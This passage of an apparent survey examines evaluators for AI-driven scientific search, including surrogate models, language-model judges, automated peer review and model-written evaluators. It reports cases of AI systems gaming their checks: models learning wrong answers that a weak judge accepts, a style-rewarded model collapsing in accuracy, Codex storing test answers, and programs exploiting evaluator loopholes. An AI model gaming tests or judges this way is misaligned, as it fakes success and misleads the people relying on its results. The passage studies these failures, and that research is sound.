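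All five of the "real" evaluators are simulators, and some are much simpler than the systems they represent. The optical task uses two dimensions instead of three. In the network task, the program is supposed to react to a queue of data, but its input comes only from a simple model of the queue. The evaluator records the program's decisions and replays them in ns-3, a more detailed simulator, so the program can't respond to what happens there. The experiment shows that Janus can reduce calls to a simulator, but not that the resulting designs work in practice or that the savings would be as large with noisy physical tests.

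Using a conventional surrogate gave worse results than using none on four of the five tasks. The surrogate converted each program's code into a list of numbers and predicted similar scores for programs with similar lists. But changing a charging current from 5 to 50 adds only one character to the code and could destroy the battery. Surrogates therefore don't always save evaluations, and a poor one can use up the available evaluations on bad candidates.

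Janus also depends on a capable language model. On the battery task, it outperformed the simpler search throughout when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, it finished ahead but did worse on average over the whole budget.

The surrogates also need extra language-model calls. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real evaluation as the search without surrogates. On the optical task, it saved only eight evaluations and, going by these averages, used almost four times as many tokens to reach the target. The extra tokens would be worthwhile if each evaluation took ten hours, but not if it took a second.

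A simpler option is to have a language model predict each program's quality directly. Zheng and colleagues propose this for database design, where benchmarking one candidate took them about four hours. At that rate, 100 candidates would take almost 17 days. Their language model would read the code and discard weak designs before the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the model was given up to 50 earlier programs with their scores and predicted the score of a new one. This method made slower progress than Janus on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens per real evaluation.

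## Language models as judges of quality and interest

A real test can correct a Janus surrogate's bad prediction, but some aims have no such test. No program can measure whether a research question is worth asking, and formulas for measuring how interesting something is tend to reward the wrong thing. A formula that rewards novelty, for example, would score a robot highly for repeatedly arranging the same cutlery in new patterns. Researchers have therefore tried *language-model judges*, which score candidates that have no programmed check.

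### Open-endedness

A search for the best packing of 26 circles has one fixed score to maximize, but other systems have no final goal. *VoyagerVision* (2025) defines open-endedness as the ability to keep producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Roughly, something is novel if the observer couldn't have predicted it, and learnable if studying earlier products helps to predict later ones. Television static never repeats, but it isn't learnable because watching it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. A clock is easy to learn, so it soon becomes predictable and stops being novel.

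Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests that people or language models could be the observer, and its definition doesn't rule out a system that observes itself. Such a system could meet its own standard forever without producing anything that people find new.

### Choosing what to learn next

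The early work used judges to choose training tasks for an AI agent. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The system measures how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently. Tasks with larger changes get more weight, because they are neither too easy nor too hard.
2. A language model reads a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent already does well, then labels the other tasks as interesting or boring.
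3. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
4. It draws tasks at random in proportion to their weights, trains the agent on them and returns to step 1.

One test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. If the 105 possible tasks had equal weights, the agent would spend 14 percent of its training on the interesting ones. Labelling every repetitive task correctly would raise that share to over 99 percent.

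The table shows how many tasks the agent learned in Crafter and in BabyAI, a simple grid world:

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and a judge | 82 | 14 | 8 |

These results, from ten runs per method, are good evidence that a judge can keep an agent from wasting time on repetition. They are weaker evidence that a judge can recognize a good new question, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. The games' own code, rather than the judge, determined whether the agent succeeded.

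*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads a few related tasks from an archive, including some that the agent failed, and proposes a new task. It then writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a check for success. A judge compares the proposal with similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. A simulated robot trains on the remaining tasks, and the archive records its successes and failures.

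The researchers compared this system with a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor filtered them. The full system produced more varied tasks and solved more tasks that a language model judged interesting. The second measure favours a system that already selects tasks for a language model's approval. In one run the judge discarded only one of 23 tasks, so much of the benefit may have come from asking for interesting tasks rather than from filtering them.

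*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) later extends the idea to images, using models that can visually inspect agents' behavior to choose their training tasks.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested whether language models and people find the same things interesting by having 63 people and 12 models rate mathematics problems based on school competitions. The models' average ratings explained between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the human group explained 72 percent of the variation in the other half's ratings.

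The models seemed to rely heavily on difficulty when rating interest, though. Reasoning models' difficulty ratings explained at least 90 percent of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47 percent for individual people. A search that used such a judge might collect hard problems instead of interesting ones. The study used only 18 problems, one of them the sum 28 + 13, so it provides little evidence about how models judge research questions.

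### Automated peer review

The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI and university researchers, generates ideas, runs machine learning experiments, writes papers and reviews them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested its first automated reviewer on 500 conference submissions and reported roughly human-level accuracy. A newer version combines five reviews into one decision. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, compared its decisions with those of a major conference. The human figures come from an experiment in which separate groups of reviewers assessed the same papers:

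| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | Random decisions, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Bad papers accepted | 17% | 52% | 50% |
| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% | 48% |

Here "good" and "bad" mean only that the conference, or the other group of reviewers, accepted or rejected the paper. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad papers, so it doesn't show that people reject many good papers while the automated reviewer accepts many bad ones. For a search, accepting bad papers is the worse mistake. If one generated paper in ten is good, 24 percent of the papers people accept will be good, but only 15 percent of those the automated reviewer accepts.

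Yamada and colleagues also used the reviewer to argue that newer language models write better papers. That conclusion depends on whether the reviewer scores newer models' papers higher for their quality or just for their writing style. Human reviewers saw only three papers, which the team chose from a larger set. One scored above the acceptance threshold of a workshop that accepts about 70 percent of submissions. The team judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

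*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test, found the reviewer too strict instead. The reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including all five that people had accepted, and accepted one that people had rejected. Ten papers are too few for a reliable error rate, but the contrast suggests that a judge's strictness can vary greatly with its version and the papers it reviews.

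Experts also disagree about what is significant. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. When two scientists assessed the same point, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60 percent on how significant it was. A language model judging significance therefore has no clear standard to match.

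### Biases in language-model judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists three known biases. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in a list, its length, or the fact that the judging model wrote it. Position bias is the easiest to correct, since the system can ask again with the order reversed and ignore verdicts that change. Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be better.

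The third bias matters most when one language model judges papers written by another. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, found that one automated reviewer accepted AI-generated papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers treat this gap as a sign of bias, but a real difference in quality could also explain it, since no person read the generated papers.

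Rewarding style can also sharply reduce accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports training a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a handwritten formula that rewarded lawyerly writing. The model's score rose steadily while its accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model had probably stopped giving clear answers to most questions. A language-model judge that favours the same style could have a similar effect.

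### Training against a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured what happens when a model trains against a judge that never changes. Small language models learned to solve school mathematics problems, and the reward depended on how strongly a judge believed that the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 150 training steps had these effects on new problems:

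| Size of the judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the smallest judge, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge always accepted. The largest judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but the share it accepted still rose from 16 to 47 percent during training. It also accepted a solution from a larger model that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

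Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter model still didn't clearly improve, so the judge isn't the only reason it failed to get better. But its accuracy stayed at about 32 percent, so the judge's errors appear to explain the earlier fall to 9 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about five percentage points with this reward but didn't clearly improve with any judge. These are small models in a single-author preprint, and Wang trained them instead of running an evolutionary search. But a search would also favour whatever the judge accepts, so it could find the same weaknesses.

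### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

One response is to keep improving the judge. Iacob and colleagues introduced the Red Queen Gödel Machine in June 2026, and later revised the paper with newer models. The system keeps an archive of workspaces, each with code for agents that do a task, judges that score their work, and another agent that edits the code. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one judge scores all the agents' work and doesn't change.
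2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival judges and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, called the anchor. For research papers, these are human decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if it scores higher on this test.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes the old judge's scores, so that it doesn't compare agents by two different standards.

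The test score allows for luck by taking the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which represents the uncertainty about the true accuracy of a judge with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones. A judge that gets nine of ten examples right scores about 0.64, while one that gets 80 of 100 right scores about 0.73.

In the paper-writing experiment, new judges also earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous judge had accepted. The resulting judge accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but it was 80 percent accurate on human papers, compared with 88 percent for the judge from an ordinary search. Nobody checked whether the AI-written papers deserved rejection, so the similar acceptance rates don't show that the new judge was fair.

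Four automated reviewers then compared the resulting writers. They accepted 39 percent of papers from the new system and 22 percent from a similar search with a fixed judge, at about the same search cost. One of the four reviewers came from the new system itself, but without it the rates were still 42 and 26 percent. The reviewers disagreed widely. For papers by the same writer, Sakana's reviewer accepted 2 percent and another accepted 81 percent. The new papers appealed more to automated reviewers, but only human readers could show whether they were better research.

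A smaller experiment shows why the reviewer has to change. With a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer's decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

For olympiad proofs, the new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed prover. Without the grader that evolved alongside the new prover, the averages were 4.03 for the new prover and 4.08 for the human-designed one, so there is no clear evidence that the new prover is better.

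The coding results are more reliable because automatic tests checked the programs. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the new system solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, and the search with a fixed evaluator solved 21. On Polyglot, a second benchmark, the new system solved 119 of 166 tasks and the fixed-evaluator search solved 116. These margins are small, and on both benchmarks the evolved judge supplemented the tests rather than replacing them.

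The design depends on the anchor because its trusted verdicts are used to choose the judge. This saves work because new papers don't all need trusted verdicts, and a judge chosen with 100 labelled papers can score thousands of others. But a small anchor leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the formula given earlier for test instances, a single judge's accuracy measured on 100 papers could be off by 0.14. The anchor also contains human-written papers, while the judge has to score AI-written ones, which may have different faults.

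### Does a judge extend the search?

Supporters of language-model judges can point to OMNI, where the judge chose what to try and ordinary code measured success. A bad choice wasted training but couldn't cause a failure to be counted as a success. Faldor and colleagues add that recognizing a good idea is often easier for a language model than producing one. If so, a judge can improve a search even when the judge and the generator use the same model.

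Sceptics reply that this works only because something else checks the result. If the judge's verdict is final, the search can score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires the reliable verdicts that the judge was supposed to replace. Wang could detect the failure because school mathematics problems have known answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* therefore argues that self-improving agents also need deterministic checks.

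The best argument for using language models as judges is that science has never had an exact evaluator for good ideas. In the conference experiment, one group of human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that another group had accepted, yet research still makes progress. But conference reviewers normally see only a few versions of a paper, while a search can submit thousands to the same judge. Scientists can also repeat an experiment after publication, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

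The experiments support using judges to choose what to test next, but give little support for using them to decide what is true or valuable. That may change as judges improve, though Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor also limits what a judge can learn. For example, a judge that perfectly matched past conference decisions would repeat the reviewers' mistakes, including rejecting good papers.

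## The human work of writing objectives and evaluators

The Red Queen Gödel Machine chose its judges with a set of trusted human verdicts. Searches with programmed evaluators depend on people too, before the run and often during it:

| What people supply | Example | What papers usually report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Packing 26 circles in a square | Successes, less often failures |
| Formulation as a score | Maximize the sum of the radii | The final version |
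| Evaluator's code | The check for overlapping circles | The final version |
| Test instances | 20 lists of items for bin packing | The final set |
| Starting program | A six-by-six grid of circles | Often included |
| Hints | Hexagonal patterns are common in dense packings | Sometimes included |
| Repairs after exploits | Rejecting signals of the wrong length | A few examples |
| Interpretation of the result | Turning a program into a conjecture | The conclusion, without the time it took |

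The last column is a rough judgement, because papers mostly describe the setup that worked and leave out the abandoned versions, the failed runs and the hours people spent.

### Ten runs per problem

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* describes these steps more openly than most papers. Gergely Bérczi, a geometer, used AlphaEvolve on three problems outside his field. One was to reconstruct a graph from a deck of cards. Each card shows the graph with one point and its lines removed and the remaining points unlabeled.

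The evaluator has to hide the original labels, so it renumbers the points on every card at random. If the points kept their numbers, a line between points 1 and 2 would still appear on the card that lacks point 3, and a program could copy the lines from the cards.

The version for planar graphs, which can be drawn without any lines crossing, had another weakness. Early evaluators compared cards by a fingerprint that two different graphs can share, so a search could have scored well by matching fingerprints instead of graphs. Bérczi switched to exact comparisons, at least for the smaller tests. The evaluators also gave partial credit for matching simple features, such as the number of lines. He found this essential early in the search, but kept the credit too small to outweigh a better match with the deck.

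Bérczi ran about ten experiments per problem, each lasting a few hours to two days, and used them to improve the tests and close loopholes. For one family of graphs, the final program reconstructed all 1,420 test cases. He then worked out which features of the deck the program relied on and stated a conjecture about the graphs it can handle. Language models wrote some of the evaluator code and summarized the runs, but the conjecture came from his own analysis.

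### Hours, hints and experts

In the 67-problem study, preparation took up to a few hours per problem on average. At three hours each, preparing all 67 would take 201 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks. That is little time for so many research problems, but it covers only the preparation, and the team had become better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice.

Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They base this on experience, not a controlled comparison, but one of their experiments shows that a single sentence can make a large difference.

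The experiment concerned Nikodym sets in a finite plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to make the set as small as possible, and mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of q log q points. When the team repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a small multiple of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result.

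For q = 101², or 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. Ignoring constants, the hint led to sets that left out about 11 times as many points. The paper appears to describe only one experiment of each kind, so luck may have contributed. The team could give this hint only because the answer was in the literature, whereas nobody knows which bound is achievable on an open problem.

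Soon after Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Davis (2025) objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the company hadn't published how much human time, how much computing or how many attempts with different settings the results had taken. It had named the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, but not the more than 37 others. Because the system has many optional settings, Davis also found it unclear how well it works without tuning.

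The 67-problem study, published five months later, answered part of this objection by including the failures and an average preparation time. But the average doesn't show how long the preparation for any particular record took. Gideoni and colleagues ran $20 searches with prompts that contained little expert knowledge. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, their best result was 438, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, so the difference could come from computing, human advice or the system itself.

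A later study, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They created over 2,300 experiments, or about 209 each, and published several papers. Participants often launched a short trial, watched how it developed and restarted it with changes, so one published result may follow many unpublished attempts. They didn't have to pay for computing and could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help. With a tighter budget, they would probably have run fewer experiments and planned each one more carefully.

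### What a sound evaluator needs

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to divide an evaluator into three tiers. The first checks that the code can run and is safe and permitted. A program that fails gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores it. The second tier checks correctness, and the third measures performance, such as speed or the result of a simulation. When the goal is to improve a machine learning system, the third tier should use separate validation data.

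The guidance recommends partial credit in the second tier. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, because AlphaEvolve discards programs with no score and the search would otherwise lose a nearly correct idea. Google Cloud also tells users to calculate scores in the evaluator's code rather than with a language model. Ordinary code always gives the same score for the same test results, and people can inspect the formula.

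Users still have to decide how to combine the tiers. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed multiplied by the speedup. A program that passes four of five tests and runs twice as fast scores 1.6, while a correct program that runs 1.5 times as fast scores 1.5, so the faulty program ranks higher. It is safer to start with the share of tests passed and add the speedup only if a program passes every test. The faulty program then scores 0.8, and the correct one scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

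Designing partial credit can also require knowledge of the subject. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. The search stalled because the score changed only when the number of cuts did. One possible fix was to reward cuts that slice most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99 percent of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore incomplete solutions but still favour complete ones.

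### Evaluators written by language models

The mathematicians in that study described a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. In internal tests, the drafts were sometimes wrong at first, often because the user's description lacked details. Users therefore tried the evaluator on the starting program and looked at the scores and pictures of the output before launching a search that could last for days. A second AI agent checked the setup for known loopholes.

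Some loopholes still got through. One program defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". Participants had to notice such tricks and work out what the evaluator should have required. Asking the assistant to change one function also sometimes ruined the rest of the evaluator. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write the code, so the assistant did remove an obstacle. But the study relies mainly on interviews and usage records, and it doesn't measure how often the drafts were wrong.

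Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, did measure the accuracy of model-written evaluators. They used MCPMark, a benchmark that asks AI agents to do jobs such as reorganizing files. Its developers report that each task and its checking program took experts several hours. With these human-written programs as a standard, Li and colleagues tested a method with four steps:

1. A language model reads the instructions and invents final states that are right, wrong or almost right, with the verdict each should get.
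2. It writes an evaluator and revises it until it gives enough of the expected verdicts.
3. The evaluator stays fixed while a search improves the agent's instructions.
4. If the evaluator accepts a wrong result, the model compares that result with a good one, adds new tests based on the difference and repairs the evaluator.

For 30 file tasks, evaluators written by Claude agreed with the human-written programs on all 141 invented states. However, Claude had also invented the states, so anything it overlooked could be missing from both the states and the evaluators. On 122 states that agents produced later, Claude's evaluators agreed with the human-written programs 113 times. They wrongly rejected six good states and accepted three bad ones. In one of the three, eight empty folders each needed a placeholder file but the evaluator checked only five, which took three lines of code to fix.

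Three wrong acceptances among 75 bad states is a rate of 4 percent, though three cases allow only a rough estimate. At that rate, if only one candidate in 10,000 were good, fewer than one in 400 accepted candidates would be good.

The evaluators were still useful for improving agents. A search guided by their scores raised the weaker of two agents from 6 to 18 correct tasks out of 30, according to the human-written programs. Li and colleagues didn't compare the search with a simpler method on the same budget, so some of this gain may come from repeated attempts. The approach worked less well on 21 database tasks. Fifteen evaluators were accurate enough to use in a search, three weren't, and the other three tasks depended on information that an evaluator couldn't access.

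Li and colleagues also used the human-written programs to determine which evaluators were good enough to use, find the three wrong acceptances and confirm the good results used in the repairs. They considered replacing these checks by flagging every accepted result from the weaker agent that differed from the stronger agent's result. This would have caught all three errors but also flagged 10 of 18 correct results, so a person would have had to review 13 of 21 results. The researchers didn't record how much work it took to build the evaluators, so the study doesn't establish how much expert time the method would save.

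Other systems choose among model-written evaluators using different evidence. In Janus, Liu and colleagues keep or discard surrogates according to real test results. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a search for control programs in which language-model judges vote on the evaluators. All the evaluators score the same recordings of the starting program, and the winner then stays fixed. The vote happens before the search produces any program that might exploit the evaluator, and the judges may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Real test results are a stronger check because they don't depend on a language model's judgment.

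These methods replace much of the coding with review. Review can be quicker, but the reviewer still has to understand the problem, because an evaluator can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. Lean, similarly, can accept a proof of a misstated theorem.

### Decisive work or a shared cost

The results of Gideoni and colleagues support the view that people do the decisive part of the work. On their Fourier analysis problem, restating the problem improved the result about 20 times as much as search alone did, based on rounded figures. They point out that people usually design the search space, expert hints and evaluation method, and that the search systems leave all three fixed.

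Human work after a search can be just as important. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. Georgiev and colleagues used simpler surfaces and more random choices, and their construction improved on both AlphaEvolve's and the best known one. They still credit AlphaEvolve's construction as a valuable starting point.

The opposing view is that a small amount of human work can serve many problems. Changing one number lets the circle-packing evaluator check 27 circles instead of 26. If an evaluator takes 20 hours to write and repair but serves 50 versions of a problem, the human work averages 24 minutes per version. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective on large collections of loosely related problems, such as packing problems.

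Advice and repairs can be reused too. AlphaEvolve's developers put their experience with formulations and loopholes into the assistant's prompts, so new users don't have to rediscover it. When a benchmark's maintainers fix an exploit, all its users benefit, although the flaw may have affected all of them until then.

Which view fits better depends on how new the problem is. For a new kind of problem, a poor formulation can limit every search method, as it did in Fourier analysis. By the fiftieth packing problem, people have already done most of the difficult work, and each result can take very little effort. But a circle-packing evaluator doesn't help with Nikodym sets, so a researcher with a new kind of problem needs to know how long it took to write the first evaluator, including the failed versions.

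## Whether evaluators predict which AI research is automated first

If a search can't start until somebody has written an evaluator, AI systems may first take over the research tasks that already have good ones. The best-known argument for this is the AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's rule" of July 2025. His website now calls it a law, but a copy of the essay reposted by LimX Dynamics has "verifier's rule" in its title.

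### The claim

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from tasks such as sudoku, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. His rule has two parts. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. And AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

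1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

These conditions mostly cover exactness, cost and noise, but none separately addresses gameability, the weakness that let Codex pass the C compiler tests with a table of stored answers.

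Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He argued that the best single predictor of whether AI will do a task well is now whether the task is verifiable, because a system can practise a verifiable task many times and get a reward for each attempt.

Wei's rule applies to tasks of every kind. Applied to AI research, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

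1. Search and training make faster progress when they get more feedback.
2. Feedback is cheapest where evaluators are good.
3. AI research tasks differ widely in how good their evaluators are.
4. Therefore, AI systems will automate the tasks with good evaluators first.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else has a larger effect on the order in which research is automated. It also requires "automate" to mean doing a task as well as the people who do it now, because a company could hand over a task without being able to tell whether the AI does it well. The order in which companies delegate tasks that way needn't depend on the quality of evaluators.

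### Feedback and rapid progress

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

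Anthropic reports these figures about its own models and warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the figure of 52 doesn't apply to real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative because the code and the checks stayed the same. It shows very fast progress on one well-scored task, but the models also improved at many other things that year, so it can't show that the scoring was the reason.

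In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a broader kind of research. They picked ten faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), partly because public benchmarks already measured them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with all five agents.

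The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unchanged scores zero.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, a tool that uses language models to stage conversations and score another model's behaviour.

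Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. But the timing supports the first premise. On the four faults where a human idea achieved any valid improvement, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake it, which suggests that their advantage came more from repeated feedback than from better first ideas.

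Another Anthropic project, in which the people had more time, studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a known performance gap that it closed. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

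### Evaluators that people can build

The second premise is close to true by definition, since a quick, reliable check makes feedback easy to get. However, people can change how easy a task is to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for many programming problems. The order of automation may therefore depend on which evaluators people decide to write. That fits the claim but makes it less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster also has to guess which evaluators those will be.

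Some evaluators will be hard to write. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to optimize when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each score would be slow to obtain. Even quick feedback isn't always enough. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalize.

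The premise also fits search better than training. In a blog post on verifiability, Kim distinguishes problems whose own solutions can be checked from problems that only resemble others with known answers. Search requires the first kind, but training can help with the second, as when a model practises on old competition problems and then tries a new one. A research task with no evaluator could therefore still benefit from evaluators written for similar tasks. Training on automatically checkable problems has become common, and in a review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy calls it the main new stage in building language models in 2025.

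### How AI research tasks differ

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sorts research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack clear criteria, and experts may reasonably disagree about them. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong, so asking more people doesn't give a reliable score.

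Bowkis and colleagues argue that work on making AI more capable usually targets things that are easy to measure. Alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems behave as intended, is harder to evaluate. Its real goal is that a deployed system won't cause serious harm, and nobody can safely test that by giving the system an opportunity to cause it. If they are right, and automation depends on quick, exact evaluators, AI should automate capability research before alignment research.

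The study by Chen and colleagues shows why that prediction is too broad. Agents already do well at one alignment research task, reducing sycophancy on a benchmark. Another, judging whether all the available evidence shows that a new model is safe to release, has no evaluator. The prediction therefore has to be about individual tasks, since one field can contain some that have evaluators and some that don't.

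A single project can contain both kinds too. In a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems by Cheng and colleagues, designing and evaluating algorithms, the stages that Cheng and colleagues automate, took about 42 percent of research time. If those stages took no time at all, a project would still be only about 1.7 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.416) ≈ 1.7

The rest of the time goes to tasks such as choosing the problem, building the simulator and writing the paper. Anthropic describes a similar effect in its own work, where faster coding has made human review a bottleneck.

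### Work that passes tests and work that people accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its code changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none of the 15 ready to use. They estimated that the four needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs each. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

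A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes to real software by running tests. Four maintainers of software in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five models, and most of these changes had passed the tests. To measure how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

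Some rejected changes were badly written, and some broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests missed real faults as well as poor style. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had no chance to respond to the reviews as a human developer would.

This gap shows that tests overstate how useful the code is, but the change in the gap over time is a better test of the claim about automation. If AI improves mainly at what tests measure, test scores should rise faster than human approval as new models are released. Test scores did rise faster, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. But when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

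Research questions without a test are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and, according to the team's account in AI as Normal Technology, clearly rejected both.

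The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues. The main agents' budget was probably no smaller than the one in that study. Chen and colleagues spent at most $960 in model fees on each fault (about $4 an hour for each agent), plus the cost of training. A weaker model or a tighter budget is therefore unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

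The lack of a score might explain the failures on both papers, but the two groups of agents also faced different standards. One had to improve a small model's benchmark results, while the other had to satisfy experts who had already worked on the same question. Two papers are also a very small sample. A system that succeeded half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time.

### What Anthropic says people still do

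Anthropic says people remain better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. It tested part of this by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models received the work up to each of those points and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done.

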